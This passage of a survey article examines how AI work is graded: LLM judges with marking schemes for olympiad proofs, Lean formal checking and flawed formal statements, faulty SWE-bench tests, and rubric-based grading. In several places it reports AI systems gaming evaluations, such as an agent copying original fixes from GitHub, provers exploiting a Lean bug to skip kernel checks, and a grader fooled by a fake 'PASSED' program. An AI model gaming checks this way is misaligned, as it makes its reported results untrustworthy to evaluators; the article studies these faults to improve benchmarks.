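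Part of the gain may come from sharing a standard, because the experts had used the same marking schemes as the judges. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme for each problem, its marks moved further from the experts', which gives some support to this explanation.

In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) give a partial answer. They had a judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, grade two sets of AI-written proofs. One had 385 solutions to 2025 IMO and US olympiad problems, with human marks from MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions. Many of these solutions had scored zero, so the researchers kept only a fraction of those. The other set had 90 solutions to IMO shortlist problems. People had graded these solutions on a general four-level scale, so their grades were not based on the marking schemes the judge used.

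| Method | Average error, MathArena | Average error, IMO shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Give every proof the average mark | 1.87 | 1.68 |
| Judge with nothing | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Judge with a similar model solution | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Judge with a similar solution and a marking scheme | 1.49 | 1.26 |

On both sets, the judge with no materials had a larger average error than a grader who gave every proof the same mark. It still separated complete proofs from incomplete ones fairly well, but it was poor at assigning partial credit. The marking scheme again brought most of the improvement. Averaging several attempts by the judge with no materials didn't consistently help, so extra computing time doesn't seem to explain the gain.

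Luong and colleagues introduced Google DeepMind's IMO-Bench, which includes results for judges with and without model solutions and grading guidelines, but from different tests. In one test, a Gemini judge with both materials scored 14 AI systems on 60 proof problems. The systems' average scores correlated with those from human experts at 0.96 on the 30 basic problems and 0.93 on the 30 advanced ones. In the other, judges with neither material graded 1,000 proofs, which were split roughly evenly among four grades. The most accurate judge, o3, was right 54% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

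The gap between 0.96 and 54% is weak evidence of the materials' value, because an average over 30 problems hides many mistakes on individual proofs. A judge can rank systems well and still be unreliable for grading one student's work.

A newer experiment found a smaller benefit. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in model solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad, producing 48 flawed proofs. They measured agreement with a form of kappa that penalizes large differences more than small ones. Two human experts reached 0.76 with each other. Without a model solution or marking scheme, none of the 14 language models tested scored above 0.53. Providing both added only 0.06 on average, and every language model stayed below 0.70. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B did worse with these materials, because they often failed to follow the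 model solution and invented details.

Every proof in this experiment started out as the model solution, so the results don't show how well a marking scheme works on a proof that takes an unexpected route. But they do show that much depends on how the judge applies the scheme. In one procedure, the judge writes a defense of each possible mark from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rates how fair the defenses are, concentrating on the most promising marks. With this procedure, Gemini 3 Pro's kappa was 0.63, up from 0.45 with a majority vote over 16 ordinary gradings. The marking schemes were the same in both cases, so much of the earlier shortfall was verdict error.

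### Giving credit for another route

The simplest remedy for a narrow marking scheme is to tell graders not to follow it too literally. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which had 48 experts grade university-level proofs, told them to give full credit to any logically complete proof, whatever approach it took. Language-model judges are given similar instructions. The judge's prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) calls the scheme "advisory guidance, not a script". One prompt in *QED-Nano* (2026) puts the validity of the reasoning ahead of the scheme, but also requires the judge to follow the scheme when assigning points.

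Freedom to depart from the marking scheme helps only if the judge can use it well. Ma and colleagues compared a flexible instruction, which let judges match other valid approaches to equivalent steps in the scheme, with a strict one that penalized departures. The flexible instruction lowered o3's average error from 1.10 to 0.96, but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 1.23 to 1.34 and o4-mini's from 1.27 to 1.37, as both graded more leniently. Strict instructions make a weaker judge less likely to accept a flawed proof, but they risk rejecting good proofs that the scheme's writer hadn't thought of.

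Luong and colleagues describe an AI system's proof for a geometry problem that a human grader gave 6 out of 7 and the automatic judge gave 0. The proof took a route that appeared in neither the model solution nor the guidelines. Its main lemma was false as written because it omitted a condition, but the condition was easy to supply and the rest of the proof was complete.

Part of this was a verdict error, since the judge mistook a repairable gap for a fatal one. The judge's instructions also made partial credit hard to earn. They allowed only marks of 7, 6, 1 and 0, and generally reserved the 1 for progress listed in the guidelines. A half-finished proof by an unexpected route would therefore usually earn 0, although a complete one could still earn 7.

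*When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) reports that a model sometimes marked students down because their approach differed from the instructor's. Graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed with each other on 87% of their marks for solution quality, but the model agreed with the graduates on only 67%. The model was also stricter in other ways, so penalizing different approaches explains only part of that gap.

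Another remedy is to write a separate marking scheme for each approach. Mahdavi and colleagues gathered many solutions to each problem from an online forum and used a model to group them by approach. The judge finds the group closest to the proof it is grading and uses a marking scheme based on that group. In the divisibility example, the factoring proof would get its own scheme, with points for factoring, for identifying the multiple of 3 and for identifying the even number.

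This procedure combines several references with a rubric, and it should work well when someone has already posted a solution that uses the same approach as the proof being graded. A proof by a new method still has to be graded against the most similar reference. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) used the same procedure and checked it on 90 human-graded proofs. A single grading by one model, Nemotron, had a correlation of only 0.56 with the human marks. Averaging five gradings raised the correlation to 0.73, and combining Nemotron with Gemini raised it above 0.8.

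The wording of marking schemes still matters when the judges are more capable. MathArena used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 together to grade solutions to the 2026 US olympiad, and its team then reviewed every solution by hand. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that small phrasing problems in the schemes often misled the judges and were a major source of disagreement with the human grades.

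### How Lean checks a proof

Formal checking does away with the model solution and the marking scheme. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, is the best-known tool for it. The process has four steps:

1. Someone writes the theorem in Lean. The claim in the example becomes a line of code meaning "for every positive integer n, 6 divides n³ − n".
2. A person or an AI system writes a proof in the same language. It can use theorems from Lean's library, and commands called tactics that fill in routine steps.
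3. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps.
4. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems. If one step fails, the kernel rejects the proof.

The induction proof and the factoring proof both pass, because the kernel checks each one on its own. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof or whether the tactics have faults, since the kernel checks whatever they produce. The result also covers every positive integer, whereas a software test covers only the inputs someone chose to try.

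A human grader can only mark an argument they understand, and a judge that relies on a model solution can only mark problems that someone has already solved. The kernel has neither limit, because it applies the same rules to a textbook exercise as to a proof that no mathematician could have found.

An AI proof of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős illustrates both this strength and the remaining weakness. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes how Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved a formal statement of Erdős Problem 124 on its own, with no model solution to imitate. But the statement was weaker than the problem Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

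Formal checking also gives no partial credit, because the kernel only accepts or rejects, so a proof with one missing step simply fails. Writing a formal proof may take a person ten times as long as writing an ordinary one, according to *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025). AI systems can now do much of that writing, but someone still has to check that the theorem being proved is the intended one.

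### Stating the wrong theorem

A formal statement can be wrong in ways that are easy to overlook. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. The rule (a − b) + b = a therefore fails for some natural numbers, such as a = 2 and b = 3, where the left side is 3. It holds for integers, and the two versions look almost identical in code.

The original problem may also be wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a problem about the equation x² + y² − 1 = 4xy that gives the solutions as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. For n = 1 this means x = 2 and y = 5, which makes the left side 28 and the right side 40. The formula has x and u swapped. With the correct formula, n = 1 gives x = 1 and y = 4, and both sides equal 16.

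miniF2F, a widely used set of 488 competition problems in ordinary language and in Lean, shows how common mismatches can be. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh checked all of it by hand and found that the two versions disagreed for more than half of the problems. They classed 88 formal statements as simplified and another 81 as excessively simplified, for instance because they left out part of the problem or added a helpful assumption. Another 16 were impossible to prove.

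The researchers released two corrected versions. One fixes the errors but keeps answers that the original had given away. The other restores the competition wording, so a system often has to find the answer as well as prove it. These are the shares of the 244 test problems that five AI provers solved, starting from the formal statements:

| Prover | Original | Corrected | Competition wording |
|---|---|---|---|
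| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 50.0% | 41.0% | 38.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 58.2% | 48.4% | 46.3% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 65.2% | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 73.4% | 68.1% | 64.4% |
| Goedel-V2 | 82.0% | 74.2% | 72.5% |

Correcting the errors lowered every score by 5 to 10 points, mainly because many problems had been too easy, but didn't change the order of the provers. Other errors had held scores down. The test set contained 13 of the 16 impossible statements, so a flawless prover could have scored at most 94.7% on the original. After correction, Goedel-V2 solved 8 of those 13.

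Ammanamanchi and colleagues isolated this second effect by correcting 20 impossible statements from four benchmarks. Two provers had solved none of the original statements, but one solved 3 of the corrected versions and the other solved 2.

A false formal statement does less damage to rankings than a wrong gold answer. A system can gain points by repeating a wrong gold answer, but no system can prove a false statement if the checker is sound, so every system loses the same points. Statements that are too weak are more dangerous, because a system can earn credit for proving something easier than the intended problem. The extreme case is a theorem whose assumptions contradict each other, which is trivial to prove because anything follows from a contradiction. One problem in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, had this fault in an earlier version.

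Provers can also exploit faults in the software around the kernel. A bug in older versions of Lean let a tactic report success even though the kernel had never checked the theorem. At least three of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's claimed proofs relied on this bug. Lean's developers have fixed it, and evaluators can now use a stricter checker that allows only a short list of axioms.

### Who checks the translation

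If an AI system also translates the problem into Lean, a judge has to decide whether the formal statement means the same as the original, which brings back the difficulties of grading text. In the miniF2F audit, an automated judge approved 97.5% of the Herald system's translations of the original test problems, but Lean experts approved only 62.7%. For Kimina's translator, the judge approved 98.4% and the experts 90.6%.

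Such mistakes can inflate a whole pipeline's score. A pipeline with Kimina's translator and Goedel-V2 as the prover produced accepted proofs for 77.5% of the original test problems. That share fell to 49.2% when the researchers gave no credit for proofs of excessively simplified problems. On the corrected benchmark, the two figures were much closer, at 74.2% and 69.7%.

Automatic searches can help people find faulty statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran checking programs on about 10,000 statements from 13 versions of five benchmarks. The programs raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of which came with mechanical proof of a fault. These numbers aren't an error rate, because the versions overlap and 199 of the proven faults were of one kind in one benchmark, ProverBench. ProverBench's files declared statements as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, so a prover could cite them instead of proving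 them.

These programs can catch a risky subtraction but not a missing half of a question. To find such differences in meaning, the researchers tested language models on 92 problems with known faults. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the faults, but about three quarters of its warnings were false alarms, so a person who knows both the mathematics and Lean still has to make the final decision.

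## SWE-bench: hidden tests, and rubrics applied to the same code

Lean accepts any valid proof of the stated theorem. Tests are a weaker equivalent for ordinary software. They are short programs that run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right ones. The result of a test usually doesn't depend on how the code is written, so two programs that share no lines can both pass. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, uses tests to grade code written by AI systems. Several groups have audited these tests, and one has also used rubrics to grade thousands of the code changes that the tests graded, which allows an unusually direct comparison of the two methods.

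### How SWE-bench grades a code change

Each SWE-bench task comes from a fix already made to an open-source project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A user described a problem in a post called an issue, and a developer then proposed a change to fix it, called a pull request, which included new or edited tests. An AI agent receives the project's code from just before the fix, along with the text of the issue, and writes its own change, called a patch.

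OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of tests that grade the patch. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed, so they check that the patch resolves it. The regression tests pass both before and after the original fix, so they check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The agent sees none of these tests, and its patch counts as a solution only if it passes all of them.

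The original benchmark draws on 12 Python projects. In 2024, software engineers working with OpenAI reviewed 1,699 of its tasks, three engineers to a task. The 500 that seemed sound became SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Because an issue often omits details that the tests check, each Pro task also includes a written list of requirements.

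### How the original fix gets into the tests

This procedure still depends on a reference solution, even though it never compares the agent's patch with the original one. The tests come from the same pull request as the original fix and were written to confirm that this fix worked. Any choice the developer happened to make, such as a name or the wording of an error message, can therefore become a requirement for the agent's patch too.

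One example is pylint-4551, a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. A user opened an issue asking for the diagrams to show the declared types of variables. The developer who added this feature wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the new tests import it by name, although that name doesn't appear in the issue. An agent could produce correct diagrams with a helper of any other name and still fail, because the tests would stop with an error before checking the diagrams.

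In sympy-18199, the tests cover problems that aren't in the issue description given to the agent. SymPy is a library for symbolic mathematics, and the description covers a bug in which a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic misses the root zero. For example, x⁵ ≡ 289 (mod 17) has the solution x = 0, because 289 is a multiple of 17, but the function doesn't return it. The original pull request fixed this problem and two others, and the tests check all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

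Occasionally a test is wrong. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 random Pro tasks, describes an example from Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off. Flipt's developers had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of". The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so "is not one of" should return true, but the test requires false. The developers later corrected the mistake, but the benchmark kept the old test. An agent that follows the requirements therefore fails the task, because the test encodes a wrong gold answer.

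### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI published its audit of Verified in February 2026. It chose 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details, as in the Pylint example. In 18.8%, they checked functions that the description left out, as in the SymPy example. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

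OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*. But the audit found about 82 faulty tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark even if the 362 tasks it didn't audit are all sound. A flawless agent that failed all 82 would score about 84%.

Models have since scored well above that. DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Fable 5 scored 95.0% on Verified. It therefore failed 25 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that the engineers considered faulty. Some of the unstated details may be easy to guess, since an agent can study the project's conventions and choose the same name the developer did.

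Models may also have seen the answers, since the projects are public and developers train models on public code. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. In one, involving the website framework Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django may have added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the task descriptions word for word.

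A model that has memorized the original fix can outscore a more skilled one, just as a system can by repeating the errors in an answer key. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation less than five months later. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) describes an audit of all 731 public Pro tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 for closer study. AI investigators that could run the code, working with a human researcher, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, teams of five engineers per task judged 249 broken (34.1%). Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

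### Scoring 80% when 30% of tasks are broken

The best scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports the same 80.3% for Fable 5. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no agent could score above 70%.

Part of the answer is that some broken tasks are too easy. One task from NodeBB, a program for running online forums, asks the agent to let people register with an invitation and no email address. According to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, the tests always supply an email address, so they never check this. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, weak tests were the fault OpenAI's engineers named most often. Excluding those tasks from the 34.1% counted as broken raises the ceiling on scores to only about 75%, so agents must also have passed some tasks with other faults.

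The possible reasons on Pro are much the same as on Verified. OpenAI found signs of prior exposure there too, though they were rarer and no model reproduced a complete original fix. The written requirements also help, because they often describe the original fix in more detail than an agent needs to pass the tests. An agent that follows them closely will tend to make the same choices as the developer.

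Some agents looked up the answer. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a frontier model with internet access copied the original fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Nobody has published how much each of these explanations contributed to the 80.3%.

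### Repairing the benchmark

Dan and colleagues released a corrected version of Pro in October 2026. They repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, leaving 642. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining tasks, so most of the strongest agents' earlier failures had come from flaws in the tasks.

One repair concerns a program that lists the applications on a Mac. The test includes an application whose name the program can't read. The agents reported it as "Sample.app", after its folder, but the test requires "Sample". No agent had solved this task before the instructions said to remove ".app", and five out of five did afterward.

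The choice of repairs may have slightly favored Opus 5, because the researchers looked for faults by examining its failures and those of one other model. But Fable 5.1, whose failures they hadn't examined for this purpose, scored 99.1%. For each repair prompted by a confirmed flaw in the instructions, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the original fix also had to write a solution that passed the tests. The score could still include some remembered fixes, since the tasks are older than the models.

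The repairs make the benchmark fairer without making it accept more kinds of solution. Dan and colleagues kept the hidden tests almost unchanged and told the agents what the original developer had chosen. They also removed 33 tasks because their tests were too weak or checked incidental details. The best system failed only four tasks in the new version, which leaves very little room to measure improvement.

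The most common repair, made to 228 tasks, was to the grading software or its environment. The old grader ran the code but still gave some wrong verdicts. For example, if an agent had edited a data file that the hidden tests also changed, the grader couldn't install the tests and failed the patch. This caused 44 failed runs across two models.

The old grader could also pass an agent that had fixed nothing, because it ran the tests on the same machine the agent had used. Dan and colleagues showed that a script could get full marks by replacing Python with a program that prints "PASSED". The new version grades each patch on a clean copy, much as PaperBench reruns submissions on a fresh machine.

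### When tests reject good patches

Engineers need hours to find an overly strict test, so Aggarwal and Hu tried using language models. In their November 2026 paper, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each task's description and tests and judged whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. Aggarwal and Hu flagged a task only if both models answered that some would fail. This method caught 89% of the tasks known to have overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of those known to be sound. The sound tasks were clear cases, so the error rate on borderline tasks could be higher.

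The models flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified and 35% of those in Pro. The 30 best public submissions to Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others. This gap was more than 50 percentage points even among tasks that engineers had rated as equally difficult, so it isn't explained by harder tasks being more likely to be flagged.

Aggarwal and Hu tested whether the failed patches were right, since a low success rate doesn't prove it. They had Opus 5.5 rewrite the flagged tests to drop only the requirements that the issue leaves open. The rewritten tests still had to reject the old code and accept the original fix. The researchers then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests for the repair but hadn't broken anything else, and 61% passed.

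The clearest example is pylint-4661. The issue is a request for Pylint to stop storing data in its own folder in the user's home directory and to follow a common standard that puts such data in `~/.local/share`. The original test requires Pylint's cache directory instead. All 30 submissions failed the original test and passed the rewritten one.

Loosening any test lets more patches through, including bad ones. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen the tests of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches on those tasks then passed. Weaker tests probably explain less of the 61% than this result implies (nearly half), because five tasks supplied 96 of the 120 patches that passed in the control. On the other 74 tasks, only 8% of the failed patches passed.

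In a further comparison, Opus 5.5 could leave the tests unchanged and didn't see the judges' reasons for flagging a task. It left the tests for all 79 control tasks unchanged, while 49% of the patches that had failed on flagged tasks passed the revised tests. But Opus 5.5 had also been one of the judges, so it may only have repeated its earlier judgments.

The 61% is best read as an upper limit on how many of these patches should have passed. The rewritten test in pylint-4661, for example, would also accept `/tmp/pylint`, which the issue gives no reason to use. Still, the original tests almost certainly rejected many good patches.

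### When tests accept bad patches

A patch can also pass because the tests never try the case that it gets wrong. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for such patches among 11,041 that had passed Verified's tests, all from the top 30 systems at the end of 2025. Their method strengthens the tests in two stages:

1. A language model writes tests for the issue, adding some for relevant lines of code that no test has yet run.
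2. The model writes patches that are subtly wrong but pass the benchmark's original tests. It then writes further tests to catch any that still slip through.

The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or about 20%, and lowered the systems' scores by an average of 14.6 points. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand. They classified 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others.

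In django-10973, the task is to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The password must reach that program as text, so the original fix converts it. The original tests use only a password that is already text. Yu and colleagues added a test with a password that isn't text, and 25 patches that had passed before failed it.

This example also shows how easily a stronger test can become too strict. By the paper's summary, the issue is a request for a new way to pass the password and doesn't mention passwords that aren't text, so it is debatable whether a good patch has to handle them. The model could see the original fix for each task when it wrote its tests, and Yu and colleagues found that in 53 of the 500 tasks the new tests depended on details of that fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the 20%, but other tests with the same problem may remain.

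Reviewers can't always tell whether a patch is correct. An earlier study, PatchDiff, looked for inputs on which a patch and the original fix behave differently, then had people inspect 77 of the suspicious patches. According to Wu and colleagues, the reviewers judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and were uncertain about the other 51. An issue is often only a few sentences long and may not specify what the code should do in every case.

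Five systems appear in both sets of results, so they have scores under all three versions of the tests. The middle column counts every patch that passed the looser tests as a solution.

| System | Original tests | Looser tests | Stronger tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 87.8% | 62.2% |
| Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 86.0% | 65.4% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 87.6% | 61.2% |
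| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 84.4% | 63.8% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 83.8% | 61.8% |

The five systems score within 2.4 points of each other under the original tests, but each one's score differs by 21 to 26 points between the looser and the stronger tests. Rovo Dev ranks second under the looser tests and last under the stronger ones. Each set of tests corrects only one kind of fault, so a fair score would probably lie between the two results.

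Passing the tests is also weak evidence that anyone would want to use the code. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four developers who maintain projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, which they could reject for poor code quality as well as for faults in how the code worked. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that their acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points lower than the tests' pass rate. The reviewers approved only 68% of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had adopted, and the 24-point gap is adjusted for that strictness.

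### A rubric as a sample of requirements

Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, graded patches to the Verified tasks without running any code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored each project as it stood before the fix and wrote a rubric for the task. The rubrics had a median of 10 criteria, each weighted from 1 to 3. The researchers told the model to write criteria that any correct solution could meet, whatever its design. The model didn't see the original fix, and its only information about it was a suggested rubric length, which was greater for longer fixes.

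GPT-5.4 then judged each patch. It received the issue, the patch and the criteria, but not the criteria's weights. A patch's score is the weighted share of criteria it met. Writing a rubric cost about 25 cents, and judging a patch cost about half a cent.

Gerek and colleagues also give the score a statistical meaning. They imagine a complete list of requirements for each task, and the score estimates how much of that list, by weight, the patch meets. The complete list would include everything the task requires of a patch, as far as a reader can tell from the issue and the patch, with each requirement weighted as an experienced maintainer of the project would weight it. Nobody ever writes the whole list, so a rubric is a sample from it, much as an opinion poll is a sample of voters.

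On this account, specification error is a sampling problem in which the rubric omits important requirements or includes criteria that don't belong. The judge's incorrect verdicts add further error.

Gerek and colleagues measured how much each stage varies, using 400 patches for 100 tasks. When the judge marked the same patch five times with the same rubric, the scores had an average standard deviation of 0.020. When the generator wrote three rubrics for the same task, the standard deviation between them was 0.081, about four times as large. A test that only repeats the judging would therefore miss most of the variation.

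A rough calculation shows what random sampling would produce. Suppose a patch satisfies 80% of a long list of equally important requirements, and a rubric contains 10 of them chosen at random. The standard deviation of the score is then

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 10) ≈ 0.13.

The observed 0.081 is smaller, probably because the generator picks many of the same criteria each time. This overlap makes the scores more stable, but all three rubrics can still omit the same requirement, just as several references can share a mistake. The poll analogy doesn't hold here because pollsters try to sample at random.

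### How often the rubrics agree with the tests

The main study covers 7,291 patches from 15 systems. On 400 tasks, some patches had passed the tests and others had failed, so Gerek and colleagues could check whether the rubric ranked the passing ones higher. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch scores higher than a randomly chosen failing patch for the same task, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and the rubrics averaged 0.826. The rubrics scored every passing patch above every failing one on 27% of the tasks and did no better than chance on 9%.

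They also ranked the 15 systems by the average rubric score of their failing patches alone, all of which score zero on the benchmark. This ranking correlated at 0.968 with the ranking by share of tasks solved.

The simplest explanation is that better systems come closer to a solution when they fail. Detailed test records support this. Among the weakest system's failures, 4% passed at least one of the tests for the repair, compared with 30% for the strongest. But the judge may also give higher scores to the style of code that stronger models write. The correlation was just as high among patches that passed none of the tests for the repair, where the test records can't show which patches came closer.

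The rubric scores separated passing from failing patches much less clearly for the strongest system than for the weakest. For the weakest, passing patches scored 0.480 higher than failing ones on average. For the strongest, which solved 79% of the tasks it attempted, the gap was only 0.062. Faulty tests may explain part of this, since a larger share of a strong system's failures should be good patches that the tests wrongly reject. The rubrics may also miss the subtler mistakes that strong systems make, which would make them less useful for comparing the best agents.

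### Cases where they disagree

The Django task django-16667 shows how a rubric can correct an overly strict test. A form for entering dates crashed if someone submitted an enormous year. The form already handled other invalid dates by returning the submitted numbers as text. Thirteen of the 15 systems extended this to enormous years, so the form returned "9223372036854775808-12-1". The original fix returns "0-0-0" instead, and the tests require exactly that, although the issue doesn't specify what to return. All 15 patches failed the tests, but the rubric gave nine of them a perfect score.

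The same rubric gave the original fix only 0.773. Two of its criteria, worth 5 of the 22 points, require the form to return the submitted numbers, which the issue doesn't specify either. Although the rubric accepts the solution that fails the tests, it makes the same mistake as the tests by turning an open choice into a requirement. The rubric's mistake lowered the original fix's score by less than a quarter, while the test's mistake made the 13 systems fail the whole task.

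In django-14122, the rubric covered a fault that the tests missed. Django was wrongly using a default sort order when it grouped database records. One patch fixed this but also made Django ignore sort orders that a programmer had explicitly requested. The tests check only the default order, so the patch passed. The rubric had a criterion for explicit orders, which the judge correctly marked as not met. The patch scored 0.083, although most of the lost points came from other criteria. Some of those required the original fix's method, and the judge arguably misapplied others.

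Reading code can also miss a mistake that running it would immediately reveal. In astropy-8707, a task from a Python library for astronomy, a patch made the requested changes but left a stray fragment of code in another function, so Python couldn't load the file. The patch still scored 0.943 on the rubric, because the criteria covered the requested behavior but not whether the code would load. The fragment was visible in the patch, and a simple syntax checker would have found it without running the tests.

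The judge can be inconsistent even about a one-line change. The original fix for django-10914 replaces one default setting, and four systems submitted patches that made only that change. Three scored 0.76 and the fourth scored 0.24. The low average variation between repeated judgments can hide a few large differences like this one.

### Disputed tests as the standard for the rubrics

The only evidence that the rubrics work is that they agree with SWE-bench's tests, but the faults in those tests are a large part of the case for using rubrics. If a rubric correctly gave a high score to a good patch that the tests had rejected, its AUROC would fall. The AUROC of 0.826 therefore reflects mistakes in both the rubrics and the tests, and the study can't separate them.

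The AUROC also leaves out 65 tasks that none of the 15 systems solved, including django-16667. These tasks probably have many of the most doubtful tests. Aggarwal and Hu, studying a different set of systems, flagged 85% of the tasks that none of their top 30 had solved.

Gerek and colleagues also used test results to tune the instructions for writing rubrics, with an automatic search that tried different wordings on 185 tasks from Verified and Pro. The search favored wordings that gave perfect scores to patches that passed the tests and lower scores to patches that failed. A case like django-16667, in which failing patches get perfect scores, would have counted against a wording. The tuning could therefore have taught the generator to copy some of the tests' faults. It doesn't seem to have overfitted to particular tasks, though, because the AUROC was higher on the 415 Verified tasks outside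 the search (0.838) than on the 85 inside it (0.760).

Claude Sonnet 4.6 may also have memorized some of the original fixes and drawn on them when generating the rubrics, since all the fixes were public before its training ended. Among patches that passed the tests, those that resembled the original fix scored 0.872 on average, and those written differently scored 0.777. The rubrics still separated the differently written patches from failing ones, but less reliably, with an AUROC of 0.763 instead of 0.872. It is hard to know whether the model had memorized the fixes or arrived at the same approach by reading the project.

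To check the rubrics without relying on the tests, Gerek and colleagues suggest having people rank several patches for each task by how close each is to a finished solution. This would show whether the rubrics put patches in the right order, but not whether the rubrics omit important requirements. To find omissions, experts would have to list the requirements themselves without seeing the rubrics.

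## What changes when only the rubric changes

Gerek and colleagues had to check their rubrics against SWE-bench's tests, which have faults of their own. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, avoided that problem by planting known flaws in some reports and leaving others correct. They gave a judge the same reports each time and changed only the rubric.

### Reports with planted flaws

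The reports imitate those of an AI agent that inspects a company's cloud computing account for security weaknesses. Asgari and colleagues invented 12 accounts. Each has a list of facts, including two weaknesses that a report must mention and several minor ones that it may leave out. In one account, anyone on the internet can read a folder of payroll files, and logging is off, so the company couldn't tell who had opened them. A second public folder is harmless because it holds only website files.

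Each account has two correct reports and four flawed ones. One flawed report misses a weakness, one invents a weakness, one names the wrong storage account and one exaggerates what an attacker could do. The judge, usually Claude Sonnet 5.5, sees the inventory, a report and the rubric, and answers yes or no to each criterion. A report passes only if every answer is yes.

The researchers wrote a rubric of six criteria by hand for each account, and these rubrics passed 96–98% of the correct reports. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote rubrics of eight and twelve criteria, which passed 2–8%. Changing the judge made little difference. With three Claude models as judges, the hand-written rubrics passed 96–100% of the correct reports and the model-written rubrics of twelve criteria passed 0–4%.

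Nearly all the wrongful failures came from criteria that required something outside the task. For the payroll account, Opus's criteria required a report to recommend closing the public folder and to mention missing safeguards against deletion. The correct reports did neither, because they only had to describe the main weaknesses.

The experiment shows that a judge can apply a rubric faithfully and still fail nearly every good answer. It doesn't show that people write better rubrics than models, because the researchers knew which weaknesses they had planted and what they would count as correct, while Opus had only the inventory and a short description of the task. A real company might also want recommendations.

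The choice of judge mattered more when the standard was vague. With no rubric, all three judges passed every correct report. Sonnet also passed every report that missed a weakness, while Haiku passed 83% of those and Opus 75%. In another version, the judges rated each report from 1 to 5 on general qualities such as completeness, and only top marks counted as a pass. Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56% and Opus 79%.

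### When one failure is enough

Suppose a correct answer meets the first criterion with probability p₁, the second with probability p₂, and so on. If the wrongful failures are independent, the chance that it passes all k criteria is

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ.

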